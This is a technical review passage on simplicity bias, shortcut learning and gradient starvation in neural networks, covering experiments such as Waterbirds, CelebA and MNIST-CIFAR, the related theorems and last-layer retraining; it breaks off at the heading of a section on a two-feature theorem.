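# Simplicity bias and feature availability: why gradient training prefers shortcuts

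## Features, gradient training and how reliance on a feature is measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions of their input before, or instead of, complex ones. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps that lower its error on a set of labeled examples. When several properties of the input predict the labels, the trained network often uses the easiest one. This does no harm as long as that property still predicts the label wherever people use the network.

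Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They then trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. The network classified every training image correctly and was right on 97.3% of new images mixed in the same proportions. But it was right on only 60.0% of images from the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, evidently because it had learned to use the background.

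A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. The bird's appearance is a *core feature* (some papers write "stable feature") because its relation to the label holds wherever the model will be used. The background is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a spurious feature that is easy to learn and that the model relies on. *Reliance* is how much the model's predictions change when someone alters a feature or makes it uninformative.

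A network might rely on a feature because of its *predictivity* or its *availability*. Predictivity is how often the feature, used alone, gives the right training label. For the background, this is 95% of the time. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. Species determines the label in this dataset, so the bird is more predictive than the background, and predictivity alone cannot explain the network's behavior.

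### What gradient descent minimizes, and where it ends up

Most of the experiments start from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the weights that minimize the average loss on the training examples. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. For two classes, the label y is +1 or −1 and the model's output is f(x). The product u = y·f(x) is the example's *margin*, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Cross-entropy extends it to more than two classes.

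For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, one gradient step on the summed loss is

w(t+1) = w(t) + η Σₙ yₙxₙ / (1 + e^(uₙ)),

where η is the step size and n runs over the training examples. Each example moves the weights toward its own correct classification, in proportion to 1/(1 + e^u). At a margin of zero this factor is one half, and at a margin of 5 it is below 0.007. An example that the model already classifies with room to spare contributes almost nothing more to training, whichever feature produced the margin.

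Data are linearly separable if some linear model classifies every training example correctly, in which case infinitely many do. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights converges to that of the *max-margin solution* ŵ, the smallest-norm weights that give every training example a margin of at least one. The weights themselves grow without limit, roughly as ŵ·log t after t steps, but only their direction affects classification. Gradient descent approaches this direction from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size, even though the objective includes neither the norm nor the margin requirement.

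This happens because the factor in the gradient step is close to e^(−u) once the margins are large. An example with a margin of 10 therefore weighs about 22,000 times as much in the update as one with a margin of 20. Late in training, the examples nearest the decision boundary (the "support vectors") supply nearly the whole gradient, and the direction of the weights approaches a sum of those examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin solution. In a linear model, the distance from an example to the boundary, or *input-space margin*, is u divided by the norm of w. The limit is therefore the boundary that stays as far as possible from the closest training example. That boundary can favor shortcuts, even though a large margin sounds like a safeguard against them.

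Convergence is very slow. The error in direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9% between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, although its training error was already 0.07% at pass 400.

The theorem covers linear models. Soudry and colleagues could prove it for deep networks only when a single layer is trained and the pattern of active units has stopped changing. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) recounts that Lyu and Li extended it in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Even in these networks, a small weight norm does not guarantee a wide margin in the input space.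 The optimizer also matters. In Soudry and colleagues' test, Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach the max-margin solution.

Theorists often analyze a whole network with the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). In a very wide network each weight barely moves during training, so a linear expansion around the initial weights θ₀ approximates the output well: f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀). This model is linear in θ, and its training can be solved exactly. The kernel K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Its eigenfunctions are patterns that the model learns independently of one another, and under squared loss it learns those with large eigenvalues first. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) notes that kernel models generalize well when the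 target function lines up with those patterns. But the approximation keeps the gradients fixed, so it leaves out any change in what the hidden layers represent.

### What "simple" means

Researchers use the word "simple" in at least five ways. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible from a feature alone. A feature that splits the classes at a single threshold needs one piece, while their "slab" features, along which the classes alternate, need several.

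Other researchers call a function simple if it is low-frequency, meaning that its output changes slowly as the input changes. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) gave a forecasting model a signal made of one slow and one fast wave. A version that took in 16 time points at once largely missed the fast wave. This is a handicap on chaotic systems, where the fast components affect what happens next.

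A third meaning concerns the statistics of the data. Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks first learn differences between the class averages, then covariances, then higher-order structure. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and a parallel in language models, whose predictions early in training follow the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), then pairs, then triples.

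Mingard and colleagues call a function simple if it has a short description. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. Nobody can compute this in general, so they measure how well a standard algorithm compresses the function's table of outputs. Some work instead calls a feature simple if a network learns it early. This is easy to measure, but simplicity in this sense can't explain why the network learned the feature early.

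These meanings of simplicity can disagree. For example, the rule "the label is +1 if an even number of the input bits are ones" can be described in one line, but flipping any one bit flips the label, so the rule's frequency is as high as possible. If the bits are random, no statistic that omits even one of them carries any information about the label. Biderman and colleagues say that the frequency and statistics accounts are not straightforward generalizations of each other, and they wonder whether the real bias is toward patterns that are disproportionately common in the training data. Most of these measures also need carefully controlled datasets, as *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out, and a feature such as "water in the background" has no obvious number of linear pieces.

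### Simplicity bias as an explanation of generalization

Simplicity bias first attracted attention as a possible explanation for why large networks generalize. Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is a fair guide to error on new data if the class of functions a model can express is limited enough. Large networks are *overparameterized*, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example, even by memorizing it. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks could fit a standard image dataset almost perfectly even when its labels were random. The same networks generalized well when trained on the true labels. Limited capacity could not explain this, so researchers proposed that training selects simple functions among the many that fit the data, and that simple functions generalize.

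Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. They trained on 64 inputs and tested on the other 64. Exactly 2^64 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the rest. The researchers then weakened a network's simplicity bias by drawing its initial weights from a wider distribution. The weakened network generalized much worse on simple targets, and both versions did poorly on very complex ones. This is good evidence that the bias contributes to generalization, although a wider starting distribution changes other things about a network too. The bias also has to be strong enough to offset the number of functions with complexity K, which grows like 2^K. In the network that generalized well, the chance of drawing any one of them at random fell at about the same rate,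 which kept complex functions from swamping simple ones.

That last measurement used untrained networks with random weights. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, likewise trace the bias largely to the architecture, particularly the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. So gradient descent is probably not the only source of the preference for simple functions.

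Shah and colleagues objected that earlier studies had praised simplicity bias in settings where every predictive feature was simple, so those studies could not have revealed any harm. More recent work has further narrowed the claim that the bias is beneficial. Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions for each dataset. On image classification, they gained almost nothing over the ReLU. Functions that allowed more complex solutions did better on regression tasks and tabular data, and on tabular data they closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues applied a similar search to transformers, the architecture behind language models. The altered models gained little on natural language and code but learned arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks much better, in some cases two to three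 times faster.

The theoretical link between simplicity and generalization is weaker than its popularity suggests. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a *class* of models, whereas the newer explanation concerns the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. They know of no comparable theorem linking an individual model's simplicity to generalization. Description length also depends on the encoding, so a function that is short in one encoding can be long in another. The newer explanation therefore rests on an assumption that the data favor functions that are simple in the relevant sense. This seems to hold for many image tasks, as long as the test images resemble the training images. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* makes the opposite assumption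 for hard problems, that an easy solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is probably a shortcut.

### Three ways to measure reliance

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a feature is to randomize that feature. Shah and colleagues replace its value in each test example with one drawn at random from the data, which breaks its connection to the label and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. With two equally common classes, a fall in accuracy to 50% shows that the model needs the feature to do better than chance. If randomizing everything else leaves accuracy and outputs unchanged, the model relies only on that feature. The method requires a feature that can be changed separately from the rest of the input, which is easy when the feature has its own coordinates and harder in a photograph.

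A conflict test uses examples on which two features indicate different labels, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. Researchers usually report *worst-group error*, the error rate on the group of examples where it is highest. This measure works on natural data, but it does not by itself show why a model fails. A model may misclassify gulls in forests because it relies on the background, or because its training data had few such images and it memorized them.

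To judge how much a model should rely on a feature, which neither test shows, researchers compare the model with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error on the distribution that produced the data. Suppose that shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time and color 80%, with independent errors, and that the two labels are equally common. The optimal classifier follows shape whenever the two disagree, so a network that follows color shows a bias. If color were right 95% of the time, following color would be optimal, and the same behavior would not be evidence of bias. The comparison requires knowing the true distribution, so in practice researchers make it on synthetic data.

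### Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST

The bird images described above form the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Their network reached 94.8% average accuracy on CelebA and 41.1% on the worst group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
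|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

*Majority groups* are the training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and *minority groups* are those on which it disagrees. In Waterbirds, the minority groups contain only 240 images. The terms fit CelebA less well. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in its training set are blond, so "not blond" is the best guess for both. Always guessing "not blond" is 85% accurate, and gender alone cannot improve on that. Gender helps only when combined with uncertain evidence about the hair.

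Both datasets have flaws that affect small differences between methods. Three species labeled as waterbirds are landbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), so some predictions counted as errors on waterbirds are correct. The CelebA test set has only 180 images of blond men, so an accuracy near 41% on them has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

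Colored MNIST, the most artificial of the three, consists of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each tinted with a color that goes with the label in training but not in the test. The digit's shape is the core feature and the color is the spurious one. Because experimenters assign the colors, they can set the shortcut's predictivity to any value. Doing the same with the bird photographs or the portraits would require discarding or remaking images.

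## Simple and complex features that predict equally well: the slab and MNIST-CIFAR experiments

In Colored MNIST, experimenters can choose how well a shortcut predicts the label, but they have no measure of how complex color and shape are. Shah and colleagues built datasets that control both predictiveness and complexity. In most of these datasets, every feature fully or almost fully determines the label, so any preference for one feature over another must come from the network or its training.

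### Building features from blocks

Each feature in the synthetic datasets is a "block", a rule for drawing one number given the label. In the *linear* block, positive examples get numbers between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples get numbers between −1 and −0.1, so a threshold at zero separates them. In a *k-slab* block, k separate intervals alternate between the classes. With three slabs, the negatives lie in the middle and the positives on either side, so a classifier needs two thresholds.

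A feature is simpler if it needs fewer linear pieces to reach the best possible accuracy. The linear block needs one piece and a k-slab block needs k − 1, so five slabs need four and seven slabs need six. The extra pieces don't make a slab feature less predictive.

The *noisy linear* block is simple but predicts the label imperfectly. For a fraction p of examples, from both classes, its value falls between −0.1 and 0.1 and is unrelated to the label. A threshold at zero gets half of these right on average, so the best accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% when p is 0.1.

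To make a dataset, Shah and colleagues usually drew 50 numbers for each example, independently of one another given the label. They then rotated the 50-dimensional space at random so that no feature lined up with a single input. Their LMS-5 dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. MS-(5,7) has one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, so even its simplest feature is nonlinear.

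MNIST-CIFAR is the image version of the slab experiment. Each picture has a handwritten digit above a small color photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class, the digit is a zero and the photograph shows a car. In the other, the digit is a one and the photograph shows a truck. The digits correspond to the linear block and the photographs to the slabs, though here the ranking by simplicity is based on intuition rather than a count of linear pieces.

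### The randomization test

The researchers ran the randomization test described earlier twice on each trained network, once randomizing the simplest feature and once randomizing all the others together. Each time, they compared both the network's raw outputs and its accuracy.

The raw outputs matter because a network could rely partly on the slabs and still classify everything correctly without them, since the linear feature outweighs them. Randomizing the slabs would then leave accuracy unchanged but bring the outputs for the two classes closer together.

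Shah and colleagues also report the AUC, which measures how well the outputs rank positive examples above negative ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest randomized | AUC, others randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Linear | 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | One 5-slab | 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
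| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The synthetic rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the last row covers four standard image classifiers. The distribution of raw outputs also stayed essentially the same when the researchers randomized the complex features. They use *extreme* simplicity bias to mean that the network's output depends only on the simplest feature.

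A network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on the linear feature even when the data also contained 249 complex ones. Yet networks could learn the slabs when the linear feature was removed, reaching 100% accuracy from the same number of training examples. Networks still relied on the linear feature when the researchers changed the activation function, added dropout or weight decay, scaled the initial weights by anything from 0.1 to 10, or replaced SGD (gradient descent on small random batches of examples) with Adam or RMSProp.

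Starting from a network that already solved the task through seven-slab features did have an effect. The researchers blended that network's weights with random ones and continued training on data that included a linear feature. When the slab-solving weights made up half of the blend or less, the network stopped using the slabs altogether. When training started from the unblended weights, the network still relied partly on the slabs but also began using the linear feature, although the slabs alone were enough to solve the task.

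On MNIST-CIFAR, the ignored half was highly informative, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The result held for two other pairings of digits and objects, and it has replicated well. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports accuracy of about 48% with the digits randomized and 99.9% with the photographs randomized. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) used a harsher test on a four-layer network. Giving each test image a digit from the opposite class raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs left the predictions unchanged.

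### When the simple feature predicts less well

In the experiments so far, a network can ignore the complex features without losing accuracy on data like its training data. Shah and colleagues next replaced the linear feature with the noisy one, which predicts the label with at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with 49 seven-slab features that each predict it perfectly. They trained networks of six sizes and searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each size.

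The best networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% on the test set, about what the noisy feature alone allows. Randomizing that feature cut their accuracy to 50%. Yet networks of the same sizes got close to 100% when trained on the slabs without the noisy feature. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points even on the distribution that the networks were trained on. This is a problem for the view that neural networks generalize well because they prefer simple functions.

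Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% achievable with the noisy feature alone, so the networks must have memorized most of the examples that this feature gets wrong. They likely did this instead of learning the slabs because too few examples were useful for learning them. Only about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples fell in the uninformative band, where the slabs could improve on the noisy feature. The researchers showed that 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs, but not that 4,000 are. In a noisier version of the task, ensembles of ordinarily trained networks did no better, because every member misclassified the same examples.

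Transformers may have the same weakness. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes other work from that year in which researchers used transformers' extreme simplicity bias to construct datasets that these models fail to learn from when the data are noisy.

### Universal perturbations and adversarial training

A classifier that averages the evidence from d independent features is hard to fool, because an attacker has to change many of them at once. The distance from an input to the decision boundary grows like √d. If a network relies on only one feature, a perturbation whose size doesn't depend on d is enough to flip its predictions.

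Shah and colleagues confirmed this with universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that fool a network when added to any input. In LMS-5, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on the linear feature, and in MNIST-CIFAR, 99.3% fell on the digit. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had essentially the same perturbation on the synthetic data, so simplicity bias would explain why perturbations designed for one network often fool another. The small distance to the boundary need not contradict the max-margin theorem for linear models, because the margin that a nonlinear network maximizes need not be a distance in the input space.

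Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attacker has already perturbed, directly rewards a wide margin. It made the networks rely on more of the simple features but never got them to use a complex one. The researchers tested it on data with ten five-slab features and ten seven-slab features, and gave the seven-slab features wider gaps between the classes. A classifier using all 20 features could withstand perturbations of length 0.62, and one using only the five-slab features could withstand 0.30. Adversarially trained networks withstood about 0.25 by combining several five-slab features. When the researchers trained against perturbations of 0.30 or more, which a network can withstand only by using the seven-slab features, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

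On MNIST-CIFAR, it raised accuracy on perturbed images from almost zero to 98% or 99%, and the networks still ignored the photographs. (The table for this experiment labels a column of accuracies near 50% "CIFAR10-Randomized", which would imply the reverse. The label is probably a slip for the digit half, since the accompanying text and all the other results on these images point that way.)

### What the theorems prove

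Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a stripped-down dataset. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first coordinate x₁ equals y. The second coordinate x₂ is a three-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ).

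The output weights vⱼ are fixed at ±1/√k, and training adjusts only the wᵢⱼ. These start as small Gaussian values with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d). The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), which is zero once an example's margin u reaches one. The theorem requires at least on the order of d² training examples, large batches, and a dimension d that grows faster than √k log k. With high probability, after a constant number of gradient steps, the test error is close to zero and

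|w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k, while |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d)).

The weights on the linear coordinate are thus larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly √d, ignoring logarithms.

A rough calculation explains the difference. While all margins are below one, a gradient step changes wᵢⱼ in proportion to vⱼ times the average of y·xᵢ over the examples that activate unit j. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is 1 on every example, so they all push the weight the same way. For the slab coordinate, y·x₂ is 0 on negative examples and equally often +1 and −1 on positive ones, so the pushes nearly cancel. The linear weights soon reach about 2/√k, which is just enough to give every example a margin of about one without using the slab coordinate. The hinge loss is then almost zero, leaving little error for training to correct.

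The theorem does not cover deeper networks, trained output weights, a noisy linear feature or long training with the logistic loss. Because that loss never reaches zero, the network might learn to use the slab later in training.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, filled part of this gap. They first gave a definition that does not depend on hand-built blocks. A model f shows *low-dimensional* simplicity bias if there is a projection P onto a subspace of the input, with far fewer dimensions than the input itself, that meets two conditions:

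- Mixing the P part of one example x with the remaining part of any other example x′ leaves the output almost unchanged, so that f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x), where P⊥ projects onto the remaining dimensions.
- A separate model trained only on P⊥x reaches high accuracy, so the part that f ignores contains useful features.

Their theorem covers data whose coordinates are independent given the label. One coordinate separates the classes linearly, with positive examples at γ or above and negative ones at −γ or below. No other coordinate does so, but at least one separates them nonlinearly. The network has a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, and both layers learn under the cross-entropy loss from a "rich" initialization, which allows the hidden units to change substantially. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges, then under some further technical conditions it converges to a function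 proportional to

max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁).

Every coordinate except x₁ has dropped out, however many others could classify the data.

This result covers the end of training and a much wider family of datasets, but it requires γ ≥ 1. Given the theorem's other assumptions, this puts the two classes at least twice as far apart on the linear coordinate as on any other. The linear feature is therefore both the simplest and the best separated, and the theorem does not cover LMS-5, where the linear block starts at 0.1. Shah and colleagues state that their own result still holds when the gap is much smaller on the linear coordinate. Together, the two theorems make a good case for simplicity bias in one-hidden-layer networks, but the evidence for deep networks is still experimental.

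Morwani and colleagues also found low-dimensional dependence in networks they trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small set of ordinary photographs, so it isn't limited to the slab and MNIST-CIFAR datasets.

### Unlearned or underweighted?

The randomization test measures whether a network's output depends on a feature. If it doesn't, the network may never have learned the feature, or its hidden layers may compute the feature while the last layer gives it little weight. A new last layer is enough to fix the second problem but not the first, which requires changing how the whole network is trained.

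Networks usually underweight the core feature on the standard benchmarks. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every group was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. A method that uses group labels for the whole training set did about as well, reaching 91.4% and 88.9%. A linear layer can only reweight the features it receives from the layers below, so those layers must already have encoded the information about birds and hair.

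They also tested Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background, without retraining anything:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |

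The last row is surprising because that network never saw a bird on the wrong background. But all three networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many birds, so their ability to recognize birds may come from pretraining rather than from Waterbirds.

The stacked-image experiments avoid this problem because the networks started from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues put the digits 0 and 1 above one of three core features: the digits 7 and 9, pictures of coats and dresses, or CIFAR cars and trucks. The upper digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 95% and 99%, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. At 100%, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group, as Shah and colleagues would predict, but a new last layer still did well on the 7s and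 9s and on the clothes.

The researchers concluded that networks represent the core feature even in these hardest cases, but a control experiment in their appendix supports a weaker conclusion. They trained a network on the upper digits alone, so that it could not have learned the core feature, and then fitted a new last layer to the stacked images. This control reached 92.5% accuracy on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the cars and trucks. The networks trained on the full images with a perfect shortcut clearly beat the control only on the 7s and 9s, with about 99%. On the clothes and vehicles, they did no better than the control, whose features had only been trained to tell 0 from 1. The network in the original MNIST-CIFAR experiment therefore seems to have hardly learned the core feature.

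Yunis found a similar result in 2026. He trained a linear classifier on the middle layers of five networks to distinguish cars from trucks, and it reached only 65% accuracy. On five networks from later rounds of a procedure that blocks features already in use, accuracy was 69%, but with a spread of about four points. He cautions that even these numbers are probably too high, because the classifier was nearly as large as the original network.

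A small share of conflicting examples matters so much because it prevents the network from bringing its training loss close to zero with the shortcut alone. If the shortcut works on 99% of examples, the network must either learn the core feature or memorize the exceptions. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, removed the option of memorizing by giving a two-layer network fresh examples throughout training. The core feature and the shortcut were functions of separate sets of bits, such as the parity of ten bits and the parity of four. Even when the two features agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, although the shortcut delayed it. Separate groups of hidden units encoded the two features, and the shortcut's units remained after the network had learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by shrinking the weights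 on those units.

A shortcut can block the core feature without being perfect. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied inputs of d bits in which the label depends on whether two bits differ, while a third bit, the shortcut, disagrees with the label with probability λ. They proved that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, a two-layer network ends up almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it disagrees. This holds even with enough examples for the network to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. In one simulation with 100 bits, a shortcut that was right only 90% of the time still suppressed the core feature. With larger values of λ, simulated networks learned both features in separate units, but LaBonte and Muthukumar proved this only for an idealized single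 unit.

In the noisy-slab experiment, the shortcut was 95% accurate, and the networks did no better than that. When a shortcut is imperfect, learning the core feature can reduce the remaining error, but whether a network learns it also depends on how hard the feature is and how many examples require it. The optimizer matters too. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), training a new last layer recovered more of the core feature from networks trained with Adam than from those trained with SGD.

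A poor result from a new last layer is also weaker evidence than a good one, because the linear classifier can have a simplicity bias of its own. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tested this on data in which the shortcut remained. Rescaling the network's internal features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance made the linear classifier rely less on simple features and improved its worst-group accuracy, without changing the network itself. Some features that look unlearned may therefore be present in a form that an ordinary linear classifier tends not to use.

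## Gradient starvation: how a feature learned early stops others from being learned

Some of the networks in the stacked-image experiments hardly learned the core feature at all, and the logistic loss may explain why. In a linear model with weight w₁ on a shortcut and w₂ on a core feature, each gradient step changes w₂ by an amount proportional to g·y·x₂ for each example, where y is the label, x₂ is the core feature's value, and g = 1/(1 + e^u) shrinks as the example's margin u grows. Both features contribute to the margin, so the shortcut alone can raise it. If the shortcut has raised it from 0 to 5, g is about 75 times smaller, and w₂ grows about 75 times more slowly than it did at the start, however well the core feature predicts the label.

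This effect is called *gradient starvation*. It does not occur on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Those examples have negative margins, so g is above one half and they continue to train the core feature at full strength. In some settings they come to dominate the update, which helps the network learn the harder rule. Starvation is therefore worst when the shortcut has few or no exceptions.

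### Frequent features and rare ones

The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained with cross-entropy loss. In their data, every example of class 1 contains a common feature, and a fraction r also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in class 2, so either one identifies class 1 with certainty.

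Write a and b for the hidden weights on the common and the rare feature, and z for the output weight. If both features have length one, gradient descent with very small steps gives

a′ = r·z/(1 + e^(z(a+b))) + (1 − r)·z/(1 + e^(za)),

b′ = r·z/(1 + e^(z(a+b))).

The weight a appears in the denominator of b′, so learning the common feature slows down the rare one. Comparing the two lines also shows that a grows at least 1/r times as fast as b. Suppose that a starts at least 1/r times as large, and that training stops once the network assigns every class 1 example a probability of at least 1 − ε. At that moment za = log((1 − ε)/ε), so zb is at most r times that. This puts a ceiling on the network's confidence when it sees the rare feature alone:

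| Share of class 1 with the rare feature | Ceiling when training stops at 99% | Ceiling when training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A network that had learned nothing about the rare feature would give 50%.

Rarity alone would not produce such a large gap. If the rare feature appeared in a tenth of the examples but never together with the common one, and the output weight were fixed, the odds a model assigns to the right class would grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant updates. By the time the odds from the common feature reached 10,000 to 1, those from the rare feature would be about 1,000 to 1. When the common feature is also present in the rare feature's examples, the rare feature's odds reach only about 2.5 to 1. Starvation in this model severely slows learning but never stops it, because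 b′ is never zero. It becomes permanent only because training ends.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a deep network on photographs of cats and dogs after rescaling the pixels so that every dog picture was brighter than every cat picture. The network classified new pictures with the same alteration perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right, which is worse than guessing. This shows that the network relied on brightness, but it is weaker evidence that gradient starvation was the reason, because the unaltered pictures also had a range of pixel values that the network had never seen. The experiment also doesn't cleanly test the effect of how often a feature appears, since every picture showed an animal as well as a brightness level. The researchers respond that any particular detail, such as whiskers, appears in fewer pictures.

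In their equations, classes were learned faster if they were more frequent or had larger inputs. Later work combined frequency and input size into a single quantity, the strength of a feature.

### How a small shift removes a feature

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) first trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points that formed interlocking crescents in two dimensions. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network learned to separate them using only the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was almost zero, but the boundary passed very close to the data.

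The factor g accounts for the difference. Before the shift, classifying by the horizontal coordinate alone leaves some points wrong, and these keep a large gradient until the network uses the vertical coordinate to correct them. After the shift, the horizontal coordinate is enough to classify every point correctly, so the network can reduce the loss just by increasing the weight on it. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, Adam, another architecture and another coordinate system all failed to bring back the curved boundary.

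### Features as directions in the tangent kernel

To analyze this, Pezeshki and colleagues use the NTK approximation, in which the network is linear in its weights θ. They measure weights and outputs from their starting values, so the margin of example i is uᵢ = yᵢφᵢ·θ, where φᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀). The vectors yᵢφᵢ, one per training example, form the rows of a matrix. Its singular value decomposition is USVᵀ, where U and V have orthogonal columns of length one and S is diagonal. The theory's terms come from this decomposition:

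- Feature j is the jth column of V, which is a direction in the space of weights.
- The *strength* of feature j is the singular value sⱼ. Its square is an eigenvalue of the tangent kernel on the training set.
- The entry Uᵢⱼ gives the weight of feature j in example i. It is positive if the feature points toward the correct label.
- The network's *response* to feature j is zⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼuᵢ, a weighted sum of the training margins.

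Feature i *starves* feature j if the trained network would have responded less to feature j had feature i been stronger. Formally, this means dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0, where sᵢ is the strength of feature i and zⱼ* is the network's response to feature j at the end of training.

Strength in this sense does not depend on the labels. Changing an example's label flips the sign of one row of the matrix, which alters U but leaves every sⱼ the same, so strength is closer to availability than to predictivity. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), discussed below, describes a strong feature as one that correlates highly with the label, which obscures this distinction.

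These features also differ from what people usually mean by the word. The columns of U are orthogonal, so at most one of them can be positive on every example. But in the slab datasets, the linear coordinate and each slab coordinate all predict the label perfectly, so they can't all be single features in this theory's sense. "The shape of the bird" generally can't be one either. Each is likely to be a mixture of many singular directions.

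### The two-feature theorem

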